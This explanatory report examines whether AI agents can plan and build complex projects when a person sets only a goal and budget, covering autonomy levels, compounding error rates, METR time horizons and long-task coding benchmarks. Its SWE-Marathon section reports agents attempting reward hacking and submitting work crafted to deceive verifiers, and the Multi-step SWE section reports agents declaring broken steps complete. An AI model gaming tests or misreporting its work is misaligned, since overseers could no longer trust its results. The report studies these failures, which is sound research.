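# Whether AI systems could plan and build complex projects when a human only sets the goal and the budget

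## What it means for an AI to run a project by itself

An AI system runs a project by itself when a person supplies only a goal and a budget, and the system plans the work, carries it out, checks the result and recovers from its own failures. Beyond setting the goal and budget, the person can only stop the system. Software companies already sell early versions of such systems. Replit, whose tools let people build software by describing it, launched one called Missions on 17 November 2026. The company had wanted its own system for monitoring its applications, to cut costs and gain more control, so it gave Missions a budget of $3,000 and the goal of building one called DataCat (Replit, 2026). Within two days, according to the announcement, a group of AI agents had built dashboards, alerts and application tracing (a record of what a program does as it handles a request), and had tested the platform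 against measurable targets for performance and reliability.

That is a vendor's marketing for its own product, but it shows the goal and the budget clearly enough. Factory's *Working with Mission Control*, the manual for a similar product, shows more clearly that the person can halt the work. It advises users to pause the coordinating agent when a project freezes or needs to change direction, and to tell the agent what they are seeing.

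In an ordinary project, people turn the goal into a specification precise enough to build from, divide the work, buy services and materials, check the results, and decide when the project is finished. When an AI runs the whole project, agents do all of this. Deciding when the project is finished may be the most consequential job to hand over, because it also means deciding what counts as success. In Replit's Missions, the customer still makes part of that decision. One of Replit's sample goals is to win a company's first ten paying enterprise customers. The agents choose which industries and buyers to pursue, but during setup the customer specifies whether a paid pilot counts or only a signed annual contract above some minimum value. These answers change which accounts the agents pursue.

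### Agents and the software around them

AI textbooks define an agent as anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, which includes a thermostat. In current usage, an agent is an AI model that works in a loop, choosing an action, carrying it out with software tools and reading the result before choosing again. The model by itself only produces output such as text. The software around it, called a scaffold, gives it tools, memory and instructions, executes the commands it writes, returns the results and keeps it running.

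The scaffold has to help with memory because every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can consider at one time. A project that lasts for days can produce far more code, logs and abandoned attempts than fit in that window. The scaffold therefore has to store notes outside the model and bring back the relevant parts. Many scaffolds also split the work among several agents, each with its own context window.

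A project also needs a verifier, which can be a test, a program or a judge, to decide whether a piece of work is correct. Factory divides the labour among a coordinating agent, workers and validators. The coordinator first writes a "validation contract", a set of statements about how the finished software should behave. Workers write tests before they write code, and hand over a feature once they judge that it works. A separate validator then checks the feature and reports faults to the coordinator instead of fixing them, and the coordinator turns them into new tasks for later workers. This sensibly keeps workers from making the final judgment on their own work, but the coordinator that defines correct behaviour is also an AI. If it misreads the goal, the mistake can pass every later check unless the person who approves the plan catches it.

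Verifiers work well for software because a program can measure, for example, whether a page loads fast enough. Choosing the right product for a company to make is an open-ended task, meaning that the goal is vague and no automatic test can settle whether it was met. A good share of the work people would like to delegate is open-ended.

### Degrees of autonomy

Engineers have graded the independence of machines for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts companies' in-house agents by risk, traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. The car industry has a similar scale for automated driving. The framework adopts five levels for AI agents, based on the user's role, from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). That paper defines autonomy as the extent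 to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. The user is whoever made the initial request, and may be another AI.

| The user's role | Who plans the work | When the agent involves the user | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user | It helps on request and may offer suggestions | Direct everything |
| Collaborator | Both | Often, in both directions | Edit the plan, take over any task |
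| Consultant | The agent, with the user's comments | When it wants expertise, preferences or feedback | Pause the agent, ask for changes |
| Approver | The agent | When it hits a blocker, or before a consequential action | Supply what is missing, approve or refuse |
| Observer | The agent | Never | Read the logs, switch everything off |

Feng and colleagues illustrate all five levels with the same request, model and tools. A user wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT appeared. As an operator, the user does the research, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports. A collaborator gives the agent the reading and does the data analysis. A consultant reviews the agent's plan and says that work on the numbers should wait until the research questions are ready, so the agent revises the plan. An approver is shown the plan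 only for information, and the agent comes back when it needs a password or confirmation that a casual, bullet-pointed report will do. An observer receives a finished report.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, since the same model with the same tools can be given more or less of it. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every step, and a mediocre one can have a lot if it is allowed to work alone. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which in practice depends on what an agent's tools let it do. An agent whose only tool is a calculator could work unsupervised and still have very little agency.

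A person who sets a goal and a budget and can then only stop the work is close to what Feng and colleagues call an observer. The observer can follow the activity logs but cannot give input or change the agent's course. The observer's only control is an emergency off-switch that shuts down all activity. (*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* mentions monitoring in its summary of this level but omits the switch.) The budget adds a limit that the person chooses before the work starts.

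Products on sale can be less autonomous than their marketing suggests. Factory's manual says its missions are "not fire-and-forget" and recommends that users act like project managers by monitoring progress, unblocking workers and redirecting the effort when the plan has to change. This is roughly the consultant's role on the scale. Each correction, unblocking or approval is an intervention, and a claim that an AI completed a project alone means little without a count of these interventions.

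Feng and colleagues propose a more systematic measurement called an assisted evaluation. A tester picks a success threshold and first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If the agent falls short, the tester repeats the tasks with more help each round, starting with approvals only, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent reaches the threshold. The agent's level is based on the least help it needs to get there. The procedure is expensive, with up to five rounds for one agent, and the resulting level can be a misleading guide to risk. For example, an agent that can earn money on its own has a different level from one that can do so only after a user clicks "approve" once, but Feng and colleagues judge their risks to be similar.

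*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and benchmarks, states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, citing a 2025 source. Whether that is true depends heavily on what "fully autonomous" means. If autonomy is a matter of design, anyone can build a fully autonomous agent by leaving out the ways for it to consult a user. Building one that also does the job well is much harder, as the first popular attempt showed.

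### From Auto-GPT to the "self-driving company"

Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a game and software company called Significant Gravitas, released that attempt, Auto-GPT, on 30 March 2023. It was free, and anyone could modify it. According to IBM's *What is AutoGPT?*, the program split a user's high-level goal into subtasks and worked through them with OpenAI's language models, so the user didn't have to write the many prompts a chatbot would have needed. The project's page, Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, advertised a program that would "autonomously achieve whatever goal you set", but cautioned that the version under development might often be broken. According to DirectIndustry (2023), Richards himself told an interviewer that human supervision should remain essential.

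In an early test with real money, in March 2023, the writer Jackson Fall asked GPT-4 to act as an "entrepreneurial AI" with a budget of $100. It told Fall to buy a cheap domain name and set up a marketing site for eco-friendly products, according to ACS, the Australian computing society. Fall carried out the model's strategy, which is nearly the reverse of the arrangement in later proposals.

Mustafa Suleyman, who had co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and was then running Inflection AI, made the best known of those proposals a few months later. In the Turing test, proposed in 1950, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in a text conversation. Chatbots had become good enough at conversation that Suleyman thought the test revealed little about what they could do. In his "modern Turing test", an AI gets $100,000 and has to make $1 million on an online retail platform within a few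 months. It would have to design a product, deal with manufacturers and shippers, negotiate contracts and run the advertising.

Suleyman would still have a human approve various points, open the bank account and sign the contracts, according to the passage reproduced in *Will AI make a net income of at least $1 mln*, a question on the forecasting site Manifold. The question's rules also define what counts as the AI doing the work. The AI may hire a designer, but it must judge for itself whether the design is good enough, or at least choose the process for deciding.

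In June 2023 Suleyman expected that within two years an AI would pass his test of turning $100,000 into $1 million, according to Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* (2023). *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Suleyman, by then Microsoft's AI chief, still called this the next big milestone, but now specified that the AI must make the money legally. Companies and researchers have since given agents real money to trade and run shops with, though usually much less than $100,000.

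By autumn 2026 the idea had grown from a single project to a whole firm. In *The Rise of the Self-Driving Company*, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad (2026), described businesses in which people define the goals, exercise judgment and taste, and remain accountable, while agents carry out the work. He predicted that every Fortune 500 company would work this way by the end of 2030. The post introduced Replit for Business, so the forecast is also a sales pitch. Masad's agents are also less autonomous than the name "self-driving" implies, since they have clear boundaries for when to act and when to seek approval. In a summer 2026 interview, Platformer's *Replit's CEO on building a company that can run itself*, Masad said he had to direct the AI that helped him train a chess program, and compared it to a "genius intern that's also really sloppy and bad at ideas".

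### Success, reliability and control

The abilities on Suleyman's list are general, so the subject matters to the study of catastrophic risk as well as to business. An agent that can research a product, find suppliers, negotiate and persist for months could use the same abilities to commit fraud, carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon. A person might ask it to, or the agent might choose harmful means to a harmless goal. People also see less of the work when they no longer do it themselves. Feng and colleagues note that responsibility for an AI's actions becomes harder to trace as autonomy grows, and that a system made entirely of observer-level agents may be difficult to steer, debug and audit. They also point out that Anthropic's 2024 safety policy associated "low-level autonomous capabilities" with significantly higher risk, and that some researchers think nobody should develop fully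 autonomous agents.

People often conflate three questions about AI systems that run projects by themselves: whether a system can succeed once, whether it can succeed reliably, and whether people can stop it.

If Replit's account is accurate, DataCat shows that success is possible for one kind of software at one price, but a single finished project doesn't show how often attempts succeed. A company that started twenty projects and publicised the one that worked could write the same announcement as a company whose projects all worked. Measuring reliability requires counting every attempt, including the failures that nobody wrote up. How much reliability is enough depends on the use. Somebody who can easily recognise and discard a bad result may accept one success in five, and an attacker who can keep trying may not need much reliability either. A firm that hands over its payroll will need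 a higher success rate.

Neither kind of success guarantees control. An unreliable agent can do a lot of damage before anyone halts it, and a reliable one may effectively pursue the wrong goal. A stop switch is any means by which a person can halt an agent, whether or not it leaves things in a safe state. For it to help, somebody has to notice the trouble in time, and the switch has to reach every agent that is still running. Even then, it prevents only actions that have not happened yet. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action itself, so a human's prior approval does not make an action easier to undo. Deletions without a backup, payments and disclosures of private data can all be irreversible. If a person stops an agent a minute after it sends a payment, that prevents further payments but does not recover the money already sent.

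## How small error rates add up over a long project

Long projects are harder to finish reliably than short ones, partly because they contain more chances to fail. Suppose a project has n steps, an agent gets each one right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the whole. If the steps are independent, so that the outcome of one tells you nothing about the others, the probability that all of them succeed is p multiplied by itself n times:

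P(success) = p^n

An agent that is right 95% of the time at each step finishes a 20-step project only about 36% of the time. An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step finishes the same project 82% of the time, but it is more likely to fail than succeed once the project reaches 69 steps.

The same formula means that small gains in accuracy can greatly lengthen the projects an agent can finish. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearranged it to give the number of steps an agent can complete with success rate s, which is roughly ln(s)/ln(p), where p is the accuracy on each step. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9%, a gain of less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, lengthens the project that an agent can finish half the time from 69 steps to 693. For an even chance of getting a million steps right in a row, an agent can make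 no more than about one error per 1.4 million steps on average. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes an attempt to reach that kind of reliability by breaking a task into the smallest possible pieces, so that an agent could focus on one at a time. This helps most when somebody can specify the pieces in advance.

Independence is a strong assumption. Alenezi (2026), in *From Determinism to Delegation*, treats p^n as an upper bound in practice, because one error can lead to others. But dependence can also raise the success rate above p^n. An agent might either understand a project and get all 20 steps right, or misunderstand it and get them all wrong. If it understands 95% of projects, each step succeeds 95% of the time and so does the whole project. Another agent might make exactly one mistake in every project, at a random step. Each step would still succeed 95%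 of the time, but every project would fail. We therefore learn very little about a project's chance of success from the per-step rate alone.

Sinha and colleagues found in an experiment that one error can make the next more likely. They gave AI models a list of common words, each with a number, and asked for a running total as new words arrived, so the task required no planning or outside knowledge. They then planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models that reasoned in writing before answering were largely unaffected, so the problem may matter less for newer agents.

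### A half-life for AI agents

Real projects don't divide into equal, countable steps. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used time instead. Ord's hypothesis was that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of the task. The minutes are those a skilled person would need, however fast the agent works. Success then declines with task length in the way that a radioactive substance decays:

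S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the half-life, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, calls this the 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 2026) put the longest horizon of any public model at 27 hours. If the half-life formula holds, that model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 8.7 hours, and 99% of the time on tasks of about 23 minutes. It would complete a 200-hour project (five weeks of full-time human work) about 0.6% of the time.

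METR itself fits a logistic curve, in which each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by a fixed factor. The average slope in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) implies a factor of about 1.8. A 200-hour project is almost three doublings beyond a 27-hour horizon, so the odds of failure rise from even at the horizon to nearly 6 to 1. The project then succeeds about 15% of the time, some 25 times as often as under the half-life formula. For short tasks, the logistic curve predicts more failures than the half-life formula does, and it fits METR's original results better. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, while the half-life formula implies about a third.

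Ord has since abandoned the constant hazard. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, from February 2026, accepts another researcher's analysis of METR's data, which adds a parameter k to the formula:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is the half-life formula again. When k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on. Estimates of k cluster around 0.6 for AI agents, and the estimate for humans is about 0.37, so a human with the same 50% horizon as an agent would do better on very long tasks. The table applies all three curves to a 27-hour horizon.

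| Curve | 99% horizon | 80% horizon | Success on a 200-hour project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (half-life) | 23 minutes | 8.7 hours | 0.6% |
| Logistic, METR's average slope | 8 minutes | 5.4 hours | 15% |
| Falling hazard, k = 0.6 | 1.4 minutes | 4.1 hours | 10% |

The logistic and falling-hazard curves fit METR's data about equally well, and Ord concludes that 99% horizons, the lengths of task that AI systems can complete 99% of the time, are deeply uncertain. This is a problem for anyone hoping to delegate work that needs high reliability, such as payroll.

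A falling hazard can come from mixing easy and hard tasks, as Ord pointed out in 2025, even if agents don't become less likely to fail as they work. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 hours on half of all tasks and 100 hours on the rest. Its overall 50% horizon is then about 26 hours, and it completes one in eight 200-hour tasks, although its hazard stays constant within each task. Almost all of those successes are on the easier kind. Someone delegating a single project would need to know which kind it is.

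The 27-hour horizon is itself uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that a systematic error in the human completion times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The half-life estimate of the chance of success on a 200-hour project would then fall anywhere between 1 in 135,000 and 11%, while the logistic estimate would range only from about 8% to 27%. I therefore put little weight on the half-life estimate of 0.6% as a forecast.

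### Catching and retrying wrong steps

All these curves describe whole attempts, and p^n makes every wrong step final. An agent with a verifier can do better. Suppose the verifier catches each wrong step with probability d and always accepts a correct one, and the agent retries a caught step with the same chance of success as before. An attempt at a step can then end in three ways:

- The step is correct and the verifier accepts it, with probability p.
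- The step is wrong and the verifier misses the error, with probability (1−p)(1−d).
- The step is wrong and the verifier catches it, with probability (1−p)d, so the agent tries again.

Retrying continues until the verifier accepts something, so only the first two outcomes can be final. The chance that the step ends correct is the first probability divided by the sum of the first two:

P(step ends correct) = p / (p + (1−p)(1−d))

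An eight-step project in which each step is correct with probability p = 0.82 succeeds about 20% of the time without checking. If the verifier catches half of the wrong steps, each step ends correct 90% of the time and the project succeeds 43% of the time. If it catches 90% of them, those figures rise to 98% and 84%, and redoing rejected steps brings the average to only 1.2 attempts per step.

In this formula, the odds that a step ends up correct are p/(1−p), which depends only on skill, multiplied by 1/(1−d), which depends only on checking. Halving the share of errors that the verifier misses therefore doubles these odds, as does halving the odds of making an error. If the formula holds, an agent's ability to notice its own errors matters as much as its skill, and a company can make the same agent far more reliable by giving it better tests.

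The verifier only helps if it can distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones. If it rejects half of all steps at random, each step's chance of ending up correct stays at 82% and the work doubles.

Agents may also notice an error long after making it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) models this by treating a project as clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. In the paper's illustration, at each step a clean project has a 3% chance of picking up an error and a contaminated one has a 5% chance of failing for good. About 10% of projects survive 100 steps if contaminated ones can't recover, and about 60% survive if they have a 25% chance of recovering at each step.

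### Objections to the simple calculation

The retry formula overestimates the chance of success if the agent and its verifier share blind spots. An agent that has misunderstood a step may repeat the mistake on every attempt, and a verifier built on the same AI model may approve it every time. Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, asks what independent evidence remains when one model writes a change and another approves it. Suppose half of the wrong steps in the eight-step example come from such shared misunderstandings. Even if the verifier catches 90% of the other errors, the project succeeds only 43% of the time, down from 84%.

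Retries can also be less likely to succeed than first attempts. Wang and colleagues cite results from SWE-agent, an older coding system running GPT-4, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Some of that gap probably exists because harder edits are more likely to fail in the first place.

More capable models are not necessarily better at correcting their own errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a 2025 comparison of three models in which the weakest, GPT-3.5, corrected 26.8% of its own errors without outside help and the strongest corrected 16.7%. One proposed explanation is that stronger models make fewer but deeper mistakes. Those models are old, and the survey reports better results when agents can check their work against something external.

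Agents can also notice an error and still fail to fix it. Wang and colleagues had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, evidence against the error had appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agents changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it. The sample contains only failures, so it leaves out every run in which agents caught an error and fixed it, and no human checked the annotations. Still, the study suggests that the retry formula's assumption of a fresh start after each caught error is wrong. Restoring the agents' earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the fault lay in the plan or the instructions, which the agents would have followed again.

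Multiplying error rates can also overstate the risk of failure, because many errors are harmless. A clumsy variable name or an unnecessary search doesn't make a project fail. If an agent errs on 5% of steps but only one error in five is fatal, a 20-step project succeeds 82% of the time, compared with 36% if every error were fatal. Many goals can also be reached by several routes. An agent looking for a company's first ten customers can try law firms after failing with hospitals. Three independent routes, each with a 36% chance of success, give a 74% chance that at least one works, provided the agent recognises when a route has failed and still has money to try the next.

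The budget limits every kind of retry. Bhati counts tests, security scans, reviewers' time and rework as costs, along with the bill for the AI model. Restarting whole projects is especially wasteful. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *agent economics a botec on feasibility*, argues that under the half-life formula an agent's cost per success grows exponentially with task length, while a human's grows only in proportion to it. The 200-hour project in the earlier example would need about 170 attempts per success. Retrying individual steps avoids most of that expense, but it can do damage if the step acts on the outside world, for example by making the same payment twice. In one test that Wang and colleagues cite, agents that simply retried after losing a confirmation message duplicated the original action's effects in 53% of trials.

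### Observations that would show the model to be wrong

The assumption that errors are independent is the easiest to test. Researchers can measure the success rate on each step separately, multiply the rates, and compare the product with the success rate on the whole project. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) found 74% success on 20-part software workflows where independence predicted 41%, although the grading skipped some intermediate steps. *The Horizon Gap* treats independent errors only as a useful starting assumption. It also describes long runs that either go well or fail completely, which a steady error rate would not produce.

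Under the half-life formula, an agent halfway through a 54-hour task is as likely to fail in the second half as it was in the first. If agents that get halfway almost always finish, the formula is wrong for that task. Repeated attempts at the same task would test this better than comparisons between tasks, which mix easy work with hard. The formula also assumes that difficulty rises steadily with human working time. Fithian (2026) analysed 26 AIs on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty for AI barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. The chance of failure per minute of human working time therefore cannot be constant across that range.

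An experimenter could test the retry formula by changing only the verifier and keeping the agent and tasks the same. If the formula is right, success should rise by the predicted amount as d, the share of errors the verifier catches, increases, and second attempts at a step should succeed as often as first attempts. If a verifier that catches far more errors barely improves the finished projects, then agents are failing to fix the errors that are caught, or failing for reasons the verifier cannot detect.

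## Benchmarks of long tasks with checkable answers

Most of the evidence on how agents handle long work comes from software projects, because a program can check the result. Researchers put together a fixed set of projects, called a benchmark, keep at least some of the tests hidden from the agents, and count how often each agent succeeds. The best agents now complete more than half of the work in some benchmarks and less than a fifth in others.

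### How METR measures a time horizon

METR gives people and AI agents the same tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents and work as fast as they can. Typically about four people attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the task's length. Sometimes too few people succeed for this to work. Fithian notes that in an earlier set of 228 tasks, METR had no usable timings for 29% and used an expert's figure instead.

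METR then runs each agent six times on every task. It searches the runs for reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the intended work), and human reviewers settle doubtful cases. Finally, METR fits its logistic curve to the results and reads off the 50% and 80% horizons. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure at METR and first applied it to two existing sets of tasks and 66 new, shorter ones.

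METR's time horizons are based on how long tasks take people who are new to the project, whom METR compares to new hires or freelancers. An engineer who already knew the project might need much less time. On the tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than the people METR timed.

A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, and a model's success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying a failed task could therefore have helped only on the tasks with mixed results.

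### Results up to November 2026

The 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported comes from a new, harder set of tasks, which METR needed because the old ones had become too easy for agents. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and by May METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about one hour, and Kinniment and colleagues estimate that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold per year.

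METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) attributes this uncertainty to a task set that contained few very long tasks, whose lengths people had often guessed instead of measuring. In January, Cotra had predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. This forecast seemed much too low after the Opus 4.6 result, but in November METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, close to the forecast, on a different set of tasks.

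The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data under several assumptions about the human times, and the doubling time changed by no more than 10%. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because the times of those who finished understate the difficulty of a task that many professionals fail. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR hired stronger people for harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

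tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, gives METR's 80% horizon for GPT-5 as 25 minutes. That is a little under a fifth of the model's 50% horizon, much as in METR's original results. METR does not report 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

### What extrapolating the trend would show

If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the best public model will complete half of 200-hour tasks by autumn 2027. It will complete 80% of them around the middle of 2028, assuming the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons stays the same. That would be strong evidence that agents can finish five-week tasks like METR's, which are self-contained, precisely specified and automatically scored.

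Success on these benchmarks would be much weaker evidence about ordinary projects. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when the scoring is holistic instead of algorithmic. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. Its *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that these are the fields where developers can most easily train models by rewarding correct answers. METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgment, and models were weaker on those, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

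Figures from inside AI companies support the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that estimates on METR's scale are 33 times as long as the 80% horizon OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the estimates from a different index of AI capability, so some of the gap may come from the conversion.

The trend may also slow. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* attributes the recent pace to rapid growth in reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. It predicts that progress will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizable share of the computing budget and can no longer grow so quickly. METR's November estimate shows no slowdown yet, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is still a tenfold increase per year.

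Even if the trend continues, METR may be unable to confirm it. Having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and easily cost more than a million dollars, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*. With 200-hour tasks, it would take 20,000 hours.

### Tasks of 40 to 400 hours

Benchmark designers can avoid this expense by estimating how long a task would take a person. For *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) chose 20 tasks that they estimated would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. One task is to translate Kubernetes, a large program for managing fleets of servers, from one programming language to another. Another is to build a workplace chat service like Slack. The service must pass 143 automatic tests and then satisfy an AI judge that operates it. Every task comes with a solution written by a person, which proves the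 task is possible.

Desai and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model and scaffold, with five attempts at each task, for 1,300 runs in total. No combination succeeded in more than 30% of its attempts. The agents had between two and ten hours per task and were not told the limit. The strongest models tested, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, have since been overtaken, so the 30% maximum is probably out of date.

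To find out why agents failed, Desai and colleagues had GPT-5.5 read the records of 746 failed runs covering about half of the tasks. They excluded 220 runs in which the infrastructure had crashed or the evidence was unclear, and sorted the remaining 526 by main cause.

| Main cause of failure | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent submitted work that did not function | 219 | 41.6% |
| The agent ran out of time | 165 | 31.4% |
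| The agent tried to cheat | 81 | 15.4% |
| The agent gave up or stopped too early | 40 | 7.6% |
| The agent checked its work poorly | 21 | 4.0% |

Poor checking was the main cause of only 4% of these failures, but GPT-5.5 found some weakness in the agent's checking in 524 of the 526 (99.6%). Desai and colleagues conclude that better testing could plausibly have exposed the fault before the agent submitted its work. This is reasonable, but the 99.6% figure explains little about any particular failure, because a good enough test would expose almost any faulty program. The figure would be more informative alongside the same percentage for successful runs, since an agent can test badly and still be right.

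The long runs also strained the agents' memory. An average run processed 27 million tokens (fragments of words), far more than any context window holds. When the window fills, a scaffold can replace older material with a summary. In the scaffold that Desai and colleagues used to compare models, none of the 71 scored runs that used such summaries succeeded, while 8.9% of the others did. Harder tasks produce longer runs, so the summaries may not have caused the failures. Some agents got stuck repeating themselves, and one made the same tool call 877 times in a row.

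In 13.8% of the 1,300 runs, the agent took at least one action that looked like an attempt at reward hacking, and in 10.2% it submitted work that contained a clear attempt to deceive the verifier. The benchmark's defences caught all 132 of those submissions. The true rates may be higher, because the audit can only find cheating that leaves traces.

GPT-5.5 submitted such work in 26% of its runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. The scaffold also seems to matter, since reward hacking accounted for 24% of GPT-5.5's classified failures in OpenAI's own scaffold and 57% in the common one. When people rely on automatic tests to accept a delegated project, some agents are therefore likely to try to cheat the tests. An ordinary company's tests are probably less well defended than those of Desai and colleagues, who spent a lot of effort hardening theirs and ran an AI solely to find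 ways to cheat.

### Projects that build on the agent's own code

SWE-Marathon grades each task once, at the end. In real projects, the requirements keep changing after the first version works, and each new stage has to build on the existing code. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tests this with 69 projects, each a chain of 5 to 15 steps. In one project, the agent writes software that runs programs written in Lua 5.1, then upgrades it one version at a time to support Lua 5.5.

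Each step is a substantial request with a time limit of two to four hours. In one project, the reference solution to the first step alone has about 37,000 lines of code. The agent starts each later step with its own code from the previous step, including any faults. Hidden tests check the new requirements, and in most projects they also check that the old features still work. An attempt completes the project only if it passes every step.

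Zeng and colleagues gave nine models four attempts at each project. The table shows the five with the highest completion rates.

| Model | Attempts that completed the project | Projects completed within four attempts | Steps passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.5% | 31.9% | 56.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.8% | 24.6% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 10.1% | 27.5% | 40.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.1% | 21.7% | 37.7% |
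| GPT-6 Astra | 6.9% | 15.9% | 36.7% |

Thirty-eight of the 69 projects were not completed by any model. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 11.6% to 25.7%, so its lead over Fable 5.1 is only weak evidence that it is the better model.

Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of its steps. If each step succeeded or failed independently, it would complete a typical eight-step project only about 1% of the time, and a five-step project, the shortest in the benchmark, about 6% of the time. It actually completed 18.5%, so the failures must cluster, with many in some attempts and none in others.

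Successes also cluster by project. If every attempt had the same 18.5% chance of success, four attempts at each project would complete 56% of the projects, but Opus 5.5 completed only 31.9%. It succeeded in 58% of its attempts on the 22 projects it completed at least once, and never on the other 47. Paying for more attempts would help with projects like those 22, but might achieve nothing on many of the others.

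Across all nine models, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a passed step and 14.1% of those that followed a failed one. This may be because an unrepaired fault ruins later steps, since most of the tests recheck old features, or because the project is hard for that agent from beginning to end. Zeng and colleagues propose distinguishing these explanations by having the agent start each step from correct code instead of its own. If agents then passed far more of the later steps, accumulated faults would be the main problem.

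Many attempts failed before faults had much chance to accumulate. In the first fifth of a project, 54.7% of Opus 5.5's attempts had passed every step so far. By the last fifth, only 19.2% had, so more than half of the failures came near the beginning. In about half of the projects, the first step is to build a complete working system from scratch, which may be harder than the later changes.

Lack of time explains few of the failures, since only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit. In 52% of failed steps, the agent declared the step complete and mentioned no problem. In another 26%, it listed specific faults or missing features and stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. Across all the models, the verifier rejected 57% of the steps that agents reported complete without reservations. The rate was lower for Opus 5.5, at 26%, but a person who only reads such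 reports would still accept a lot of broken work.

Agents often went wrong because they tested their code against their own understanding of the requirements, and such tests tend to miss whatever the agent has misunderstood. In a project on web page layout, Fable 5.1 passed every public test but got the sizes of some elements wrong. Only two public tests covered that feature, compared with 22 hidden ones. In successful runs, agents more often found an independent standard to test against. In a project on encrypted connections, Opus 5.5 built an existing testing tool from materials on the machine and fixed the faults it revealed.

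### Rebuilding existing programs

MirrorCode provides stronger evidence that agents can finish long projects. Rein (2026) announced the benchmark in April as evidence that AI could already do some coding that takes people weeks. METR funded it and developed it with Epoch AI. An agent has to recreate an entire program without seeing the original source code, and the new program's output must match the original's exactly, including on tests the agent never sees. The 25 programs range from small utilities to software for cryptography and bioinformatics. In the first results, Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, a task the benchmark's developers believed would take a human engineer weeks.

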